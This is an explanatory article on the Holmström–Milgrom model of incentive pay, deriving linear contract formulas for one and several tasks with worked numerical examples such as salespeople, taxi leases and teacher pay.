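# The Holmström–Milgrom model of incentive pay: linear contracts, several tasks and closed-form solutions

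## The setting and the contract for a single task

The Holmström–Milgrom model is a mathematical model of incentive pay in economics. A principal offers a contract and collects the benefit of some work, and an agent does the work at a private cost. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, but she can see a performance measure that depends partly on effort and partly on chance. She pays the agent a fixed wage plus a commission on that measure. Under the model's assumptions, the best commission has an explicit formula that is short enough to work by hand.

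An employer who pays a salesperson a salary plus commission sees the month's sales but not the calls, the preparation or the patience with a difficult customer. A good month may be due more to the market than to any of these. A flat salary would give the salesperson no financial reason to make one more call. Pay by commission alone would give him a strong one, but his income would then rise and fall with the market, and if he dislikes risk he would ask for higher average pay in return. A higher commission therefore brings more effort but also increases the extra pay he needs for bearing risk. Economists use the term moral hazard for problems of this kind, where one party cannot observe what the other does.

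In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warned against taking the word "effort" literally. The same structure covers a lawyer and a client, a doctor and a patient, or a chief executive and a board.

### Where the model came from

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built the model in two papers. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987) proved that, under their assumptions, the best contract for an agent who works over a period of time is linear. They also pointed out that exponential utility, normal noise and linear pay together make the calculations easy, which probably explains much of the model's popularity. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several tasks at once and applied the model to fixed wages, asset ownership and the division of work into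 jobs.

Before he became an economist, Holmström worked as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate. He had to collect data from factories whose staff suspected that headquarters wanted to cut their investment funds. He tried to design better incentives for investment planning but, by his own account, failed.

Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Oliver Hart, who works on contracts that leave some eventualities open. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), mentioned both the work on how to weigh risk against incentives and the work on agents with many tasks. Milgrom won the prize four years later with Robert Wilson, for auction theory, according to the Nobel Prize's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*.

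Economists still build on the model. *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action* (2026) starts from the 1987 paper and its closed-form contract. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) models the same kind of agent, with constant risk aversion and costly hidden effort.

### The assumptions

The principal offers a contract of the form

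w = β + αx

where w is the agent's total pay, β the fixed wage, x the performance measure and α the commission rate, meaning the extra pay per unit of x. The agent takes the contract or leaves it. If he takes it, he chooses an effort level e, both sides then see x, and the principal pays. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a teaching note on linear contracts, sets out the events in this order and derives the one-task solution from them.

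With a single task, x is simply the agent's output in money:

x = e + ε

One unit of effort adds one unit of money to output on average. The error ε stands for everything the agent does not control, such as the state of the market or mistakes in measurement. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ².

Effort costs the agent ce²/2, where c is a positive constant. Each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. With c = 1, the first half unit costs 0.125 and the second costs 0.375. The marginal cost at effort level e, the rate at which the cost rises with effort, is ce.

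The agent's utility is exponential. If m is the money he receives minus his cost of effort, his utility is

u(m) = −exp(−rm)

The number r is the agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and a larger r means he dislikes risk more. The function's values are all negative, but only their ranking matters. The function is useful because making the agent richer by a sure amount k multiplies every utility value by the same factor exp(−rk), which leaves his ranking of risky prospects unchanged. He will therefore pay the same premium to avoid a given gamble whether he is rich or poor. This property is called constant absolute risk aversion (CARA).

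The cost of effort enters the agent's utility function as a sum of money subtracted from his pay. In many other models, it is a separate loss of utility, u(w) − c(e), and the simple algebra below does not work in those models.

The principal is risk neutral. She cares only about her expected profit, perhaps because she owns a large firm with many salespeople whose good and bad months cancel out.

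Her contract must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint is that the agent chooses the effort that is best for him under the contract. The participation constraint is that the contract must give him at least his reservation payoff, which is the value to him of his best alternative.

Both sides know r, c and σ² when they sign, so the principal can work out exactly how much effort a given contract will produce. She still cannot pay for that effort directly, because she could not prove to a court, or to the agent, that he had fallen short. Once the agent has done the work, but before anyone knows the result, his risky commission no longer serves a purpose, and both sides would gain by replacing it with a sure payment. But an agent who expected this replacement would not work in the first place. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) describes this problem for principal–agent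 models in general. The Holmström–Milgrom model avoids it by assuming that the principal can commit to the original terms.

### The certainty equivalent

The agent's certainty equivalent reduces his risky income to a single number, the sure sum of money that he values as much as the risky pay minus his effort cost.

Under the contract, his money after effort cost is

m = β + αe − ce²/2 + αε

Only the last term is random. Write A for the sure part, A = β + αe − ce²/2. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so his expected utility splits into two factors:

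E[−exp(−r(A + αε))] = −exp(−rA) × E[exp(−rαε)]

The remaining expectation has a known value. For a normal error with mean zero and variance σ², and for any number s,

E[exp(sε)] = exp(s²σ²/2)

This follows from multiplying exp(sε) by the normal density and integrating. The exponent of the product is sε − ε²/(2σ²), which equals −(ε − sσ²)²/(2σ²) + s²σ²/2 after completing the square. The first term is the exponent of a normal density with mean sσ², which integrates to one. The second term is constant, so exp(s²σ²/2) factors out of the integral.

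Now set s = −rα. The expectation becomes exp(r²α²σ²/2), and expected utility becomes

−exp(−r(A − rα²σ²/2))

A sure sum CE would give the utility −exp(−r × CE). The two are equal when CE = A − rα²σ²/2, or, written out,

CE = αe + β − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2

The first two terms are the agent's expected pay, the third is his effort cost and the fourth is the risk premium, the extra expected pay that compensates him for the variability of his pay. The premium is half of r times the variance of his pay, which is α²σ². This formula is exact for normal noise, but for most other distributions it is only approximate for small risks. Because the premium is proportional to the square of the commission, doubling the commission quadruples the premium.

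The certainty equivalent in the Nobel lecture omits the effort cost. The 1991 paper gives the full expression, and the lecture's own condition for the agent's choice of effort requires the missing term.

### Why the fixed wage only divides the surplus

The principal expects output e and expects to pay αe + β, so her expected profit is (1 − α)e − β. Adding the agent's certainty equivalent gives the total surplus of the two parties:

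S = e − ce²/2 − rα²σ²/2

The fixed wage β has dropped out. It also does not affect the agent's effort, because he receives it however hard he works. Raising β by one dollar only transfers a dollar from the principal to the agent.

Whoever makes the offer, the best commission α is the one that maximises total surplus S, and the parties can settle β afterwards. If a contract's commission did not maximise S, they could switch to the one that does and adjust β so that the agent is exactly as well off as before. He would still accept, and the principal would keep the whole gain, so the original contract cannot have been the best one for her. If the agent held the bargaining power, the same argument would work with the roles reversed. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's geometric description, the best attainable combinations of the two parties' payoffs lie on a straight line with slope −1.

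The shortcut depends on exponential (CARA) utility. Under most other utility functions, a higher fixed wage would make the agent more tolerant of risk and shrink the risk premium, so one would have to solve for α and β together. Stole calls the independence from β an artifact of the CARA assumption. The assumption is convenient and probably harmless for a monthly bonus that is small relative to the agent's wealth, but it is harder to defend for a chief executive whose fortune consists mostly of company shares.

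### The best commission

The agent moves last, so his choice comes first in the calculation. He picks e to maximise his certainty equivalent. One more unit of effort brings him α in commission and costs him ce, and he stops where the two are equal:

e = α/c

Putting this into the total surplus leaves a function of the commission alone:

S(α) = α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2

Setting its derivative to zero and multiplying by c gives

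1 − α = rcσ²α

and therefore

α* = 1/(1 + rcσ²) and e* = α*/c

In the line just before the solution, the left-hand side, 1 − α, is the net gain from a little more effort. At the agent's chosen effort, a further unit would be worth 1 to the principal and would cost the agent ce, which equals α. The right-hand side is the cost of the same extra effort in additional risk. To obtain that unit, the principal must raise the commission by c, and each unit of commission adds rσ²α to the risk premium. At the best commission, the gain equals the cost.

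If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for the level at which marginal cost equals the value of output, ce = 1, or e = 1/c. She would pay a flat wage for it, since exposing the agent to risk would no longer serve any purpose. The surplus in this case, called the first best, is 1/(2c). When she cannot observe effort, the best linear contract yields a surplus of α*/(2c). The commission rate α* is therefore also the fraction of the first-best surplus that the parties obtain, so when α* is 0.7, they obtain 70 per cent of it.

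The fixed wage follows from the participation constraint. The principal has no reason to give the agent more than his reservation payoff, so she lowers β until his certainty equivalent just equals it. If the reservation payoff is zero, then

β* = −α*²(1 − rcσ²)/(2c)

Computers can also find this contract numerically. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, wrote a general solver for contract problems and tested it on the one-task model because its exact answer is known. They fixed c at 1 and σ at 0.1 and varied r from 0.001 to 100, for which the formula gives commissions from almost 1 down to 0.5. The solver started from random contracts and converged to the exact solution across this range.

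### Two worked cases

Let r = c = 1 and the reservation payoff be zero. The performance measure has σ² = 1 in the first case and is more precise in the second, with σ² = 0.25. The first column of figures shows the benchmark in which the principal can observe effort.

| | Effort observable | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission rate α | none | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Effort e, equal to expected output | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
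| Effort cost | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.32 |
| Risk premium | 0 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Total surplus | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fixed wage β | 0.50 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Expected total pay | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

In the noisy case the formula gives α = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The agent exerts 0.5 units of effort and expects to earn 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in commission. His effort costs him 0.125 and bearing the risk costs him the equivalent of another 0.125, so the commission exactly covers both and the fixed wage is zero. The principal keeps the other half of expected output, 0.25, which is the entire surplus.

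With the more precise measure, α = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The agent works harder, expects 0.64 in commission, and bears costs of 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40. The commission alone would leave him 0.24 better off than his alternative would, so the principal sets the fixed wage at −0.24. Her own profit is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.40.

If one unit of money is $10,000, the noisy case describes a salesperson whose output has a standard deviation of $10,000. At a commission of one half, his pay has a standard deviation of $5,000, and he would give up $1,250 of expected pay to eliminate the uncertainty.

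The loss relative to the first best comes partly from the agent working less than the ideal amount and partly from the risk premium. With σ² = 1 the parties lose 0.25, half from each source. With σ² = 0.25 they lose 0.10, of which the shortfall in effort accounts for only 0.02, because the agent works close to the ideal amount. The other 0.08 is the risk premium that comes with the incentives needed to make him do so.

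A principal who copied a commission from one job to another could greatly reduce the surplus. In the noisy case, a full commission of α = 1 would bring first-best effort, but the risk premium of 0.5 would consume the whole surplus, leaving the parties no better off than under a flat wage with no effort. With the precise measure, the same commission would leave a surplus of 0.375, only 0.025 below the maximum.

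### What risk aversion, noise and effort cost do

The commission α depends on the three parameters only through their product rcσ². Doubling the agent's risk aversion has the same effect on α as doubling the variance of the measure, so one cannot tell from the contract alone whether a low commission is due to a very risk-averse agent or a noisy measure.

Greater risk aversion and more noise both raise the premium that the agent demands for a given commission, so the principal offers a lower commission. In the example, replacing the noisy measure with the precise one raises her profit from 0.25 to 0.40, so she would pay up to 0.15 for the change. The evidence is mixed on whether actual employers set weaker incentives where risk is greater.

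Since e = α/c, raising the commission by one unit raises effort by 1/c, so c measures how unresponsive the agent is. When he hardly reacts to money, a stronger incentive mostly adds risk and produces little extra effort. Holmström interprets the formula to mean that an agent whose effort responds more strongly should have a higher commission. A higher c lowers both the commission and the effort that a given commission produces. With r = σ² = 1, raising c from 1 to 2 lowers α from one half to one third and effort from one half to one sixth. The first-best surplus falls by half, from 0.50 to 0.25, but the surplus that the parties can actually obtain falls by two thirds, from 0.25 to about 0.083.

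If a unit of effort were worth p to the principal instead of 1, p would replace the 1 in the numerator of the formula. If the cost of effort were not quadratic, the second derivative of the cost function would replace c. Because that derivative would depend on e, the formula would be an equation to solve rather than an explicit answer.

For any finite values of the parameters, α* is above zero. Because the risk premium depends on the square of the commission rate, the first small piece of commission adds almost nothing to it, while the effort that commission brings is worth nearly its full value. The one-task model therefore implies that every job with a usable performance measure should include some incentive pay. Most jobs do not, and Holmstrom and Milgrom opened their 1991 paper by presenting the prevalence of fixed wages as a puzzle for the existing theory.

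A fixed wage can be optimal for a single task if even the first bit of effort has a significant marginal cost. Suppose the marginal cost of effort is 0.3 + e instead of e, again with r = σ² = 1. A commission below 0.3 now induces no effort, so even the smallest commission that does induce effort carries a substantial risk premium. The best positive level of effort is 0.2, which requires a commission of 0.5. Output is then 0.2, but the effort cost is 0.08 and the risk premium is 0.125, which leaves a loss of 0.005. The principal does better with a flat wage and no effort, although the job would yield a surplus of 0.245 if effort were observable. Incentives can thus involve a fixed cost, as noted in the 1991 paper, and some jobs may not justify it.

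### Risk neutrality and negative fixed wages

A risk-neutral agent has r = 0, so the formula gives α = 1. He needs no compensation for variable pay, so the principal has no reason to set a lower commission. Because he keeps every dollar of output, he weighs it against the effort required and chooses the first-best effort level.

The principal makes her money from the fixed wage, which is now negative. With c = 1 and a reservation payoff of zero, β = −0.5, so the agent pays her 0.5 in advance, produces 1 on average and bears an effort cost of 0.5. He breaks even, and she receives the full first-best surplus. Holmström describes this arrangement as renting the technology to the agent, and Stole describes it as selling him the enterprise. The commission is the same if the measure is perfectly precise (σ² = 0), because there is then no risk.

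Taxi drivers have long worked under contracts of this type. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017), in *Uber vs. Taxi*, write the weekly earnings of a traditional American taxi driver as fares minus a fixed lease payment L. In the model's notation, α = 1 and β = −L. An Uber driver in their account pays no lease but gives up between 20 and 25 per cent of each fare, so α lies between 0.75 and 0.80 and β is zero. At a 25 per cent fee, a driver who can lease a taxi for $100 a week is better off with the lease once his fares pass $400. *Uber versus Taxi*, the journal version, describes an experiment in which the researchers offered random samples of Boston's Uber drivers a lease on a virtual taxi medallion. The leases show that negative fixed wages exist, but not that taxi drivers are indifferent to risk, as they would have to be for the formula to justify a commission of exactly 1.

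When α is below 1, the fixed wage may still be negative, as in the second worked case. With a reservation payoff of zero, this happens whenever rcσ² is less than 1, or equivalently whenever the best commission is above one half. The sign is a poor guide to whether the job is well paid. In that example the fixed wage is −0.24, but the agent's expected total pay is 0.40, enough to cover his effort and risk.

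The sign of the fixed wage also depends on the assumed reservation payoff. Suppose the agent could get 0.3 elsewhere. With the precise measure, the commission stays at 0.8, the fixed wage rises to 0.06 and the principal keeps 0.10. With the noisy measure, the total surplus is only 0.25, so no contract satisfies both sides and the principal does not hire him. If she could observe his effort, she would hire him, because the first-best surplus of 0.5 exceeds 0.3.

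Even with a fixed wage of zero, the agent can end up owing money, because normal noise has no lower limit and output, and the commission with it, can be negative. In the noisy case his pay has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so he owes the principal money about 31 per cent of the time. With the precise measure the figure is about 16 per cent, despite the entry fee. The model assumes that he can and will pay. Many employees could not, and the law often forbids employers to demand it. If the contract must set a floor on pay, which economists call limited liability, the principal can no longer use β to recover whatever the commission gives away, and the size of the surplus then depends on how it is divided.

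## The contract formula for several tasks

The agent in the one-task model decides only how hard to work, but most employees also decide what to work on. A machine operator divides the day between producing output and maintaining the machine, and a salesperson between closing sales and keeping existing customers happy. A commission on one activity can change how much time the employee spends on the other. The 1991 paper extends the model to such jobs. The solution is again an explicit formula, but with vectors and matrices (lists and tables of numbers) in place of single numbers.

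### Efforts, costs and measures

The agent chooses an effort vector e = (e1, ..., en), which lists his effort in each of n tasks. Two tasks are enough to explain what follows, and the same formulas hold for more.

The efforts bring the principal an expected benefit B(e). The marginal value pi is the slope of B with respect to effort on task i, or how much one more unit of that effort is worth to her. In the simplest case the marginal values are constant and B(e) = p1e1 + p2e2. Holmstrom and Milgrom do not require the principal to observe this benefit. She may never learn how much a satisfied customer was worth to her, as long as she has some signal of the effort spent satisfying him.

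The agent's cost is quadratic, as before, but it now has a term in which the two efforts appear together:

C(e) = ½(K11e1² + 2K12e1e2 + K22e2²)

The marginal cost of task 1 is K11e1 + K12e2, and that of task 2 is K12e1 + K22e2. The cost matrix K collects these coefficients in a square table, written here row by row with a semicolon between the rows:

K = (K11, K12; K12, K22)

The diagonal entries K11 and K22 correspond to c in the one-task model. Each is the rate at which a task's marginal cost rises as the agent puts more effort into it. The off-diagonal entry K12 is the effect of effort on one task on the marginal cost of the other. If K12 is positive, effort on one task makes the other more costly at the margin, and the tasks are substitutes in cost. The usual example is two tasks that compete for the same working hours. If K12 is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, a salesperson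 who has studied a customer's business to sell to him may find it easier to give him good advice. For the cost function to be convex, K11K22 must exceed K12², so the interaction cannot be too strong.

A quadratic cost is less restrictive than it may appear. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, points out that it gives a linear approximation to the marginal costs of any convex cost function. The approximation is reliable only for efforts near the point where it is made.

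Each task has its own performance measure, xi = ei + εi, and the errors are jointly normal with mean zero. The noise covariance matrix is

Σ = (σ1², σ12; σ12, σ2²)

Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two errors. The off-diagonal entry σ12 is their covariance, which is positive if the errors tend to move in the same direction. A strong economy, for instance, might increase sales and also put customers in a better mood when they fill in a feedback form.

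The contract pays w = β + α1x1 + α2x2. The variance of this pay is α1²σ1² + 2α1α2σ12 + α2²σ2², and the agent's risk premium is again half of r times that variance. The total surplus is therefore

S = B(e) − C(e) − (r/2)(α1²σ1² + 2α1α2σ12 + α2²σ2²)

The fixed wage drops out for the same reason as with one task, so the best commissions are again the ones that maximise S.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation multiplies matrices by vectors. To get each entry of the product, we multiply the entries in the matching row of the matrix by the corresponding entries of the vector and add the results. The first entry of Ke is then K11e1 + K12e2, so Ke is the list of marginal costs. The first entry of Σα is σ1²α1 + σ12α2, which is the covariance between the error in measure 1 and the agent's pay.

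As in the one-task model, the agent works on each task until its marginal cost equals its commission:

α = Ke

For a general cost function, the condition is α = C′(e), where C′ is the list of marginal costs. It holds only when the agent puts positive effort into every task (an interior solution).

Now suppose the principal wants slightly more effort on task i. An extra unit is worth pi to her and costs the agent his marginal cost, which he has just set equal to αi. The net gain is pi − αi, or for all tasks together

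p − α

The extra effort also requires stronger incentives, which expose the agent to more risk. To get one more unit of e1 without changing e2, she must raise α1 by K11 and α2 by K12, because those are the amounts by which the two marginal costs rise. Raising α1 increases the risk premium at the rate r(σ1²α1 + σ12α2), as one can check by differentiating the premium, and raising α2 increases it at the rate r(σ12α1 + σ2²α2). The extra unit of e1 thus adds

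r[K11(σ1²α1 + σ12α2) + K12(σ12α1 + σ2²α2)]

to the premium. This is the first entry of the vector rKΣα, and the second entry gives the corresponding figure for e2. At the best contract, the gain from a little more effort on each task equals its cost in additional risk:

p − α = rKΣα

Moving α to the right-hand side gives

p = α + rKΣα = (I + rKΣ)α

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which leaves any vector unchanged. The inverse of a matrix, marked by the exponent −1, undoes multiplication by it, much as division does for numbers. Applying the inverse to both sides yields

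α = (I + rKΣ)⁻¹p

With one task and K = c, this becomes p/(1 + rcσ²), the formula of the one-task model.

The order of the two matrices matters because KΣ and ΣK are generally different. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of Princeton lecture notes, confirms the order by deriving the formula another way. Substituting the agent's choice e = K⁻¹α into the surplus and setting the derivative with respect to the commissions to zero gives (K⁻¹ + rΣ)α = K⁻¹p. Multiplying both sides on the left by K gives the same formula, with K before Σ.

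Holmstrom and Milgrom state the result for general benefit and cost functions, with the slopes of B in place of p and the second derivatives of C in place of K. Any interior optimum must satisfy this general formula. If costs are quadratic and marginal values are constant, commissions that satisfy it and induce positive effort in every task are also sure to be the best linear contract. With other cost functions, the formula is only an equation to solve, usually by computer, as in the one-task case. Galanti and colleagues say their numerical solver extends to problems such as contracts for several tasks with different amounts of noise.

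### Tasks that do not interact

If the tasks do not affect each other's cost and the errors are uncorrelated, all the off-diagonal entries of K and Σ are zero. Row i of the equation then contains only the commission for task i, and the solution is

αi = pi/(1 + rKiiσi²)

If measurement errors are uncorrelated and the tasks' costs are independent, the principal can set each commission as if the other tasks did not exist. The commission on a task measured without error equals the task's full marginal value, αi = pi, and the commission on any other task falls as its measurement noise increases. The commissions can no longer be set separately if the tasks compete for the agent's time or if the same market shock affects more than one measure.

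### Interactions in the principal's benefit

Tasks may also interact in their value to the principal. For example, a good reputation may be worth more to a firm that sells a lot. The formula still contains only the second derivatives of C, not those of B, because the agent does not receive B. He responds to his commissions and his own costs, so the cost matrix alone determines how a change in pay redistributes his effort.

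It does affect the answer indirectly, through the marginal values. Let r = 1, let K be the identity matrix so that the tasks have no interaction in cost, and let σ1² = 0, σ2² = 0.25 and σ12 = 0. Suppose the benefit is e1 + e2 + ½e1e2. The marginal values are now 1 + e2/2 and 1 + e1/2, so the formula gives

α1 = 1 + e2/2 and α2 = 0.8(1 + e1/2)

Since the agent sets e1 = α1 and e2 = α2, the solution is α1 = 1.75 and α2 = 1.5. If the principal could observe effort, she would ask for 2 units of each task, and the marginal value of each would be 2. Noise in the second measure lowers the first commission from 2 to 1.75, even though the first measure is exact. But the marginal value of task 1 is also 1.75 at the efforts the agent chooses, so the principal still pays the full marginal value for that task. This equality no longer holds when the tasks interact in the agent's cost function.

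### Correlated noise

Correlation between the errors changes how much risk a given pair of commissions creates for the agent. If both commissions are positive and the errors tend to move together, bad luck on one measure usually comes with bad luck on the other, so the agent's pay varies more. Negative correlation makes pay vary less, because good luck on one measure tends to partly offset bad luck on the other.

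The effect is easiest to see when the tasks are alike. Let each have a marginal value of 1, a diagonal cost entry k and an error variance v. Write the off-diagonal cost entry as θk and the covariance as ρv, where θ and ρ lie between −1 and 1. The two commissions are then equal, and each row of the formula reduces to

α = 1/(1 + rkv(1 + θ)(1 + ρ))

*Incentives for Effort* derives the formula for uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0). The cost interaction θ and the error correlation ρ enter the formula in the same way, so competition between tasks weakens incentives as much as an equal correlation between errors does. With r = k = 1 and v = 0.25, the best commission on each task is as follows.

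| | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, θ = −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| No cost interaction, θ = 0 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Substitutes, θ = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Correlation can also make it worthwhile to base pay on something the agent does not influence at all. *Incentives for Effort* considers two agents who do similar jobs and whose errors have correlation ρ. The first agent cannot affect the second agent's output, but that output helps to show whether the first was lucky. The best contract pays him a commission s on his own output and −ρs on his colleague's. If ρ is positive, a colleague's good month reduces his pay, since it suggests that the market was good for both of them. This adjustment reduces the variance of his pay by the factor 1 − ρ², so the principal can afford a higher s:

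s = 1/(1 + rcv(1 − ρ²))

With r = c = v = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the agent's commission on his own output rises from 0.50 to about 0.74, and the weight on his colleague's output is about −0.59. Two agents paid this way could collude, according to the notes. Holmström adds that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation, an effect not included in the calculation.

Measures can be linked even if their errors are not correlated. For instance, a firm's profit partly reflects the same efforts that improve its customer satisfaction scores. Dikolli, Hofmann and Kulp (2008), in *Interrelated Performance Measures, Interactive Effort, and Incentive Weights*, found that stronger links of this sort can raise or lower the commissions, depending on whether the agent's efforts are substitutes or complements. When they are substitutes, a closer link between profit and the other measures may reduce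 profit.

### A worked example with two measures

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström gives the example of an agent who sells a firm's product and also affects its reputation. The firm can count sales exactly. It judges its reputation from customer feedback, which is noisy because unhappy customers complain more readily than happy ones offer praise, and some important customers do not have time to respond.

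Let task 1 be selling and task 2 be building reputation, and suppose that a unit of effort is worth 1 in either. Let r = 1, σ1² = 0 and σ2² = 0.25. The errors have no covariance, since the first measure has no error. The tasks are substitutes, with

K = (1, 0.5; 0.5, 1)

Multiplying the matrices gives KΣ = (0, 0.125; 0, 0.25), so the equation (I + rKΣ)α = p consists of two lines:

α1 + 0.125α2 = 1

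1.25α2 = 1

The second line gives α2 = 0.8, and the first then gives α1 = 0.9. To find the efforts, solve α = Ke for e:

e1 = (4α1 − 2α2)/3 and e2 = (4α2 − 2α1)/3

The agent supplies 0.667 units of selling and 0.467 units of reputation-building. The table compares this contract with the first best and with the contract obtained by applying the one-task formula to each task separately.

| | First best | Best linear contract | Commissions set separately |
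|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on sales, α1 | none | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Commission on reputation, α2 | none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effort on sales, e1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Effort on reputation, e2 | 0.667 | 0.467 | 0.400 |
| Benefit to the principal | 1.333 | 1.133 | 1.200 |
| Effort cost | 0.667 | 0.487 | 0.560 |
| Risk premium | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Total surplus | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.560 |

With a reservation payoff of zero, the fixed wage under the best contract is −0.407. It is negative because the agent expects 0.973 in commission and needs only 0.567 to compensate him for his effort and risk.

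The parties lose 0.10 relative to the first best, 0.08 from the risk premium and 0.02 from too little work on reputation. Setting the commissions separately loses only another 0.007, or about 1 per cent of the attainable surplus, so at this level of noise the principal would lose little by ignoring the interaction. This extra loss grows as the feedback gets noisier, but the formula stops applying once σ2² exceeds 2, where it would give negative effort on reputation.

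### Why the exact measure earns less than full value

An exact measure adds no risk to the agent's pay, so the one-task model would set the commission on sales at 1. A commission of 0.9 is better because it leads the agent to put more effort into reputation-building. At the separate commissions of 1 and 0.8, his last unit of selling is worth 1 and costs him 1, so the parties lose almost nothing by giving up a little of it. His last unit of reputation-building is also worth 1 but costs him only 0.8, because the risk in the feedback has kept that commission down. Lowering α1 by 0.01 reduces selling effort by 0.0133 and raises reputation effort by 0.0067. The extra reputation effort brings a net gain of 0.2 × 0.0067, or about 0.0013. Each further cut brings the same gain, but the lost selling effort becomes more valuable relative to its cost, and the two effects balance at α1 = 0.9.

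The principal could instead use the lower commission on sales to reduce risk, as Holmström also mentions. If she cuts α1 to 0.9 and α2 to 0.75, the agent works as much on reputation as he did under the separate commissions, but his risk premium falls from 0.080 to 0.070. The surplus rises to 0.565, most of the way to the maximum.

Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, solves the general case of two tasks of which one has an exact measure. With the numbering used here, the solution is

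α2 = p2/(1 + rK22σ2²) and α1 = p1 − rK12σ2²α2

The commission on the noisy task is the same as in the one-task case, and only the commission on the exactly measured task changes. In the example, the deduction from the sales commission is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The deduction is positive only when the tasks are substitutes. If K12 were −0.5, selling would make reputation-building easier, and the best commission on sales would be 1.1, more than a sale is worth to the principal.

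A reduced commission does not mean reduced effort. The agent in the example does 0.667 units of selling, exactly the first-best amount. This is a general property of the model with quadratic costs and constant marginal values. Multiplying the condition p − α = rKΣα by the inverse of K gives

K⁻¹p − e = rΣα

The left-hand side is how far each effort falls short of the first best. The right-hand side is r times the covariance between each measure's error and the agent's pay, which is zero for a measure without error. The agent needs a commission of only 0.9 to do the first-best amount of selling because he does less reputation-building than at the first best. At the first-best efforts, his marginal cost of selling would be 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 1. With only 0.467 units of reputation-building, it is 0.9, so a commission of 1 would induce too much selling.

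Redefining the tasks so that they no longer interact in cost also gives the figure of 0.9. Budde shows that this is possible for any quadratic cost function. In the example, e1 stays and f = e2 + e1/2 replaces e2. The cost becomes ½(0.75e1² + f²), which has no joint term, and the benefit becomes 0.5e1 + f. The principal has an exact measure of e1 and can measure f by x2 + x1/2, with an error variance of 0.25. The formula for independent tasks then gives a commission of 0.5 on x1 and 0.8 on x2 + x1/2. Since the second measure includes half of x1, it adds 0.4 to the commission on sales, for a total of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

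The redefined tasks make the algebra easier but are awkward to describe as work. Raising e1 by one unit while holding f constant means selling one more unit and doing half a unit less for the firm's reputation. Budde notes the same drawback in his more general procedure, where at least one new task involves a negative amount of an old one.

### Two ways to encourage a task

When tasks are substitutes, the principal can get more effort on one task by rewarding it more or by rewarding the others less. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the second method as reducing the task's opportunity cost, which is what the agent gives up by spending time on it.

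In the example, raising the commission on reputation by 0.1 directly increases effort on that task by 0.133. Lowering the commission on sales by 0.1 indirectly increases effort on reputation by 0.067, half as much. In general, the indirect effect is K12/K11 times the direct one, so it is weak if the tasks barely compete and zero if they are independent. Cutting α1 reduces the principal's sales but leaves the risk premium unchanged, whereas raising α2 from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the premium from 0.080 to 0.101. That increase is larger when the feedback is noisier.

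The same mechanism makes it hard to judge a bonus scheme by the activity it rewards. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, shows for a general convex cost function that a stronger incentive on one task raises effort there and lowers effort on a substitute. If the firm in the example raised its sales commission from 0.9 to 1, selling effort would rise by 20 per cent, but effort on reputation would fall by 14 per cent and the total surplus would be smaller. Anyone who looked only at the sales figures would call the change a success. If the firm had no feedback from customers, it could not pay for reputation directly, and its only financial means of encouraging work on reputation would be a lower sales commission.

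## When the best contract is a fixed wage

Some parts of a job have no usable measure. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate this with the debate over tying teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and pupils' speaking and writing. Both effects are possible in the model, and which one dominates depends largely on how teaching the tested skills and teaching the untested ones interact in the teacher's cost of effort.

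### The formula for an untested task

Let task 1 be teaching basic skills and task 2 teaching higher-order thinking. The school has a test score x1 = e1 + ε1 with error variance σ², and no measure of task 2. It can therefore pay only w = β + α1x1.

Suppose that a teacher on a fixed wage does one unit of each kind of teaching anyway. The cost function is then centred on this baseline effort instead of on zero:

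C(e) = ½[K11(e1 − 1)² + 2K12(e1 − 1)(e2 − 1) + K22(e2 − 1)²]

The teacher gets no extra pay for task 2, so he works on it until its marginal cost is zero, which gives

e2 − 1 = −(K12/K22)(e1 − 1)

Each additional unit of basic-skills teaching thus changes the other kind by −K12/K22 units. Substituting this into the marginal cost of task 1, and setting that cost equal to the commission, gives

(K11 − K12²/K22)(e1 − 1) = α1

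The school now faces a one-task problem with two adjustments. An extra unit of e1 is worth p1 − p2K12/K22 to it, because the change in e2 comes with it. The marginal cost of e1 rises at the rate K11 − K12²/K22, which takes the place of c. Putting both into the one-task formula p/(1 + rcσ²) yields

α1 = (p1 − p2K12/K22)/(1 + rσ²(K11 − K12²/K22))

Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain the same expression from their general formula by letting the variance of the second measure go to infinity.

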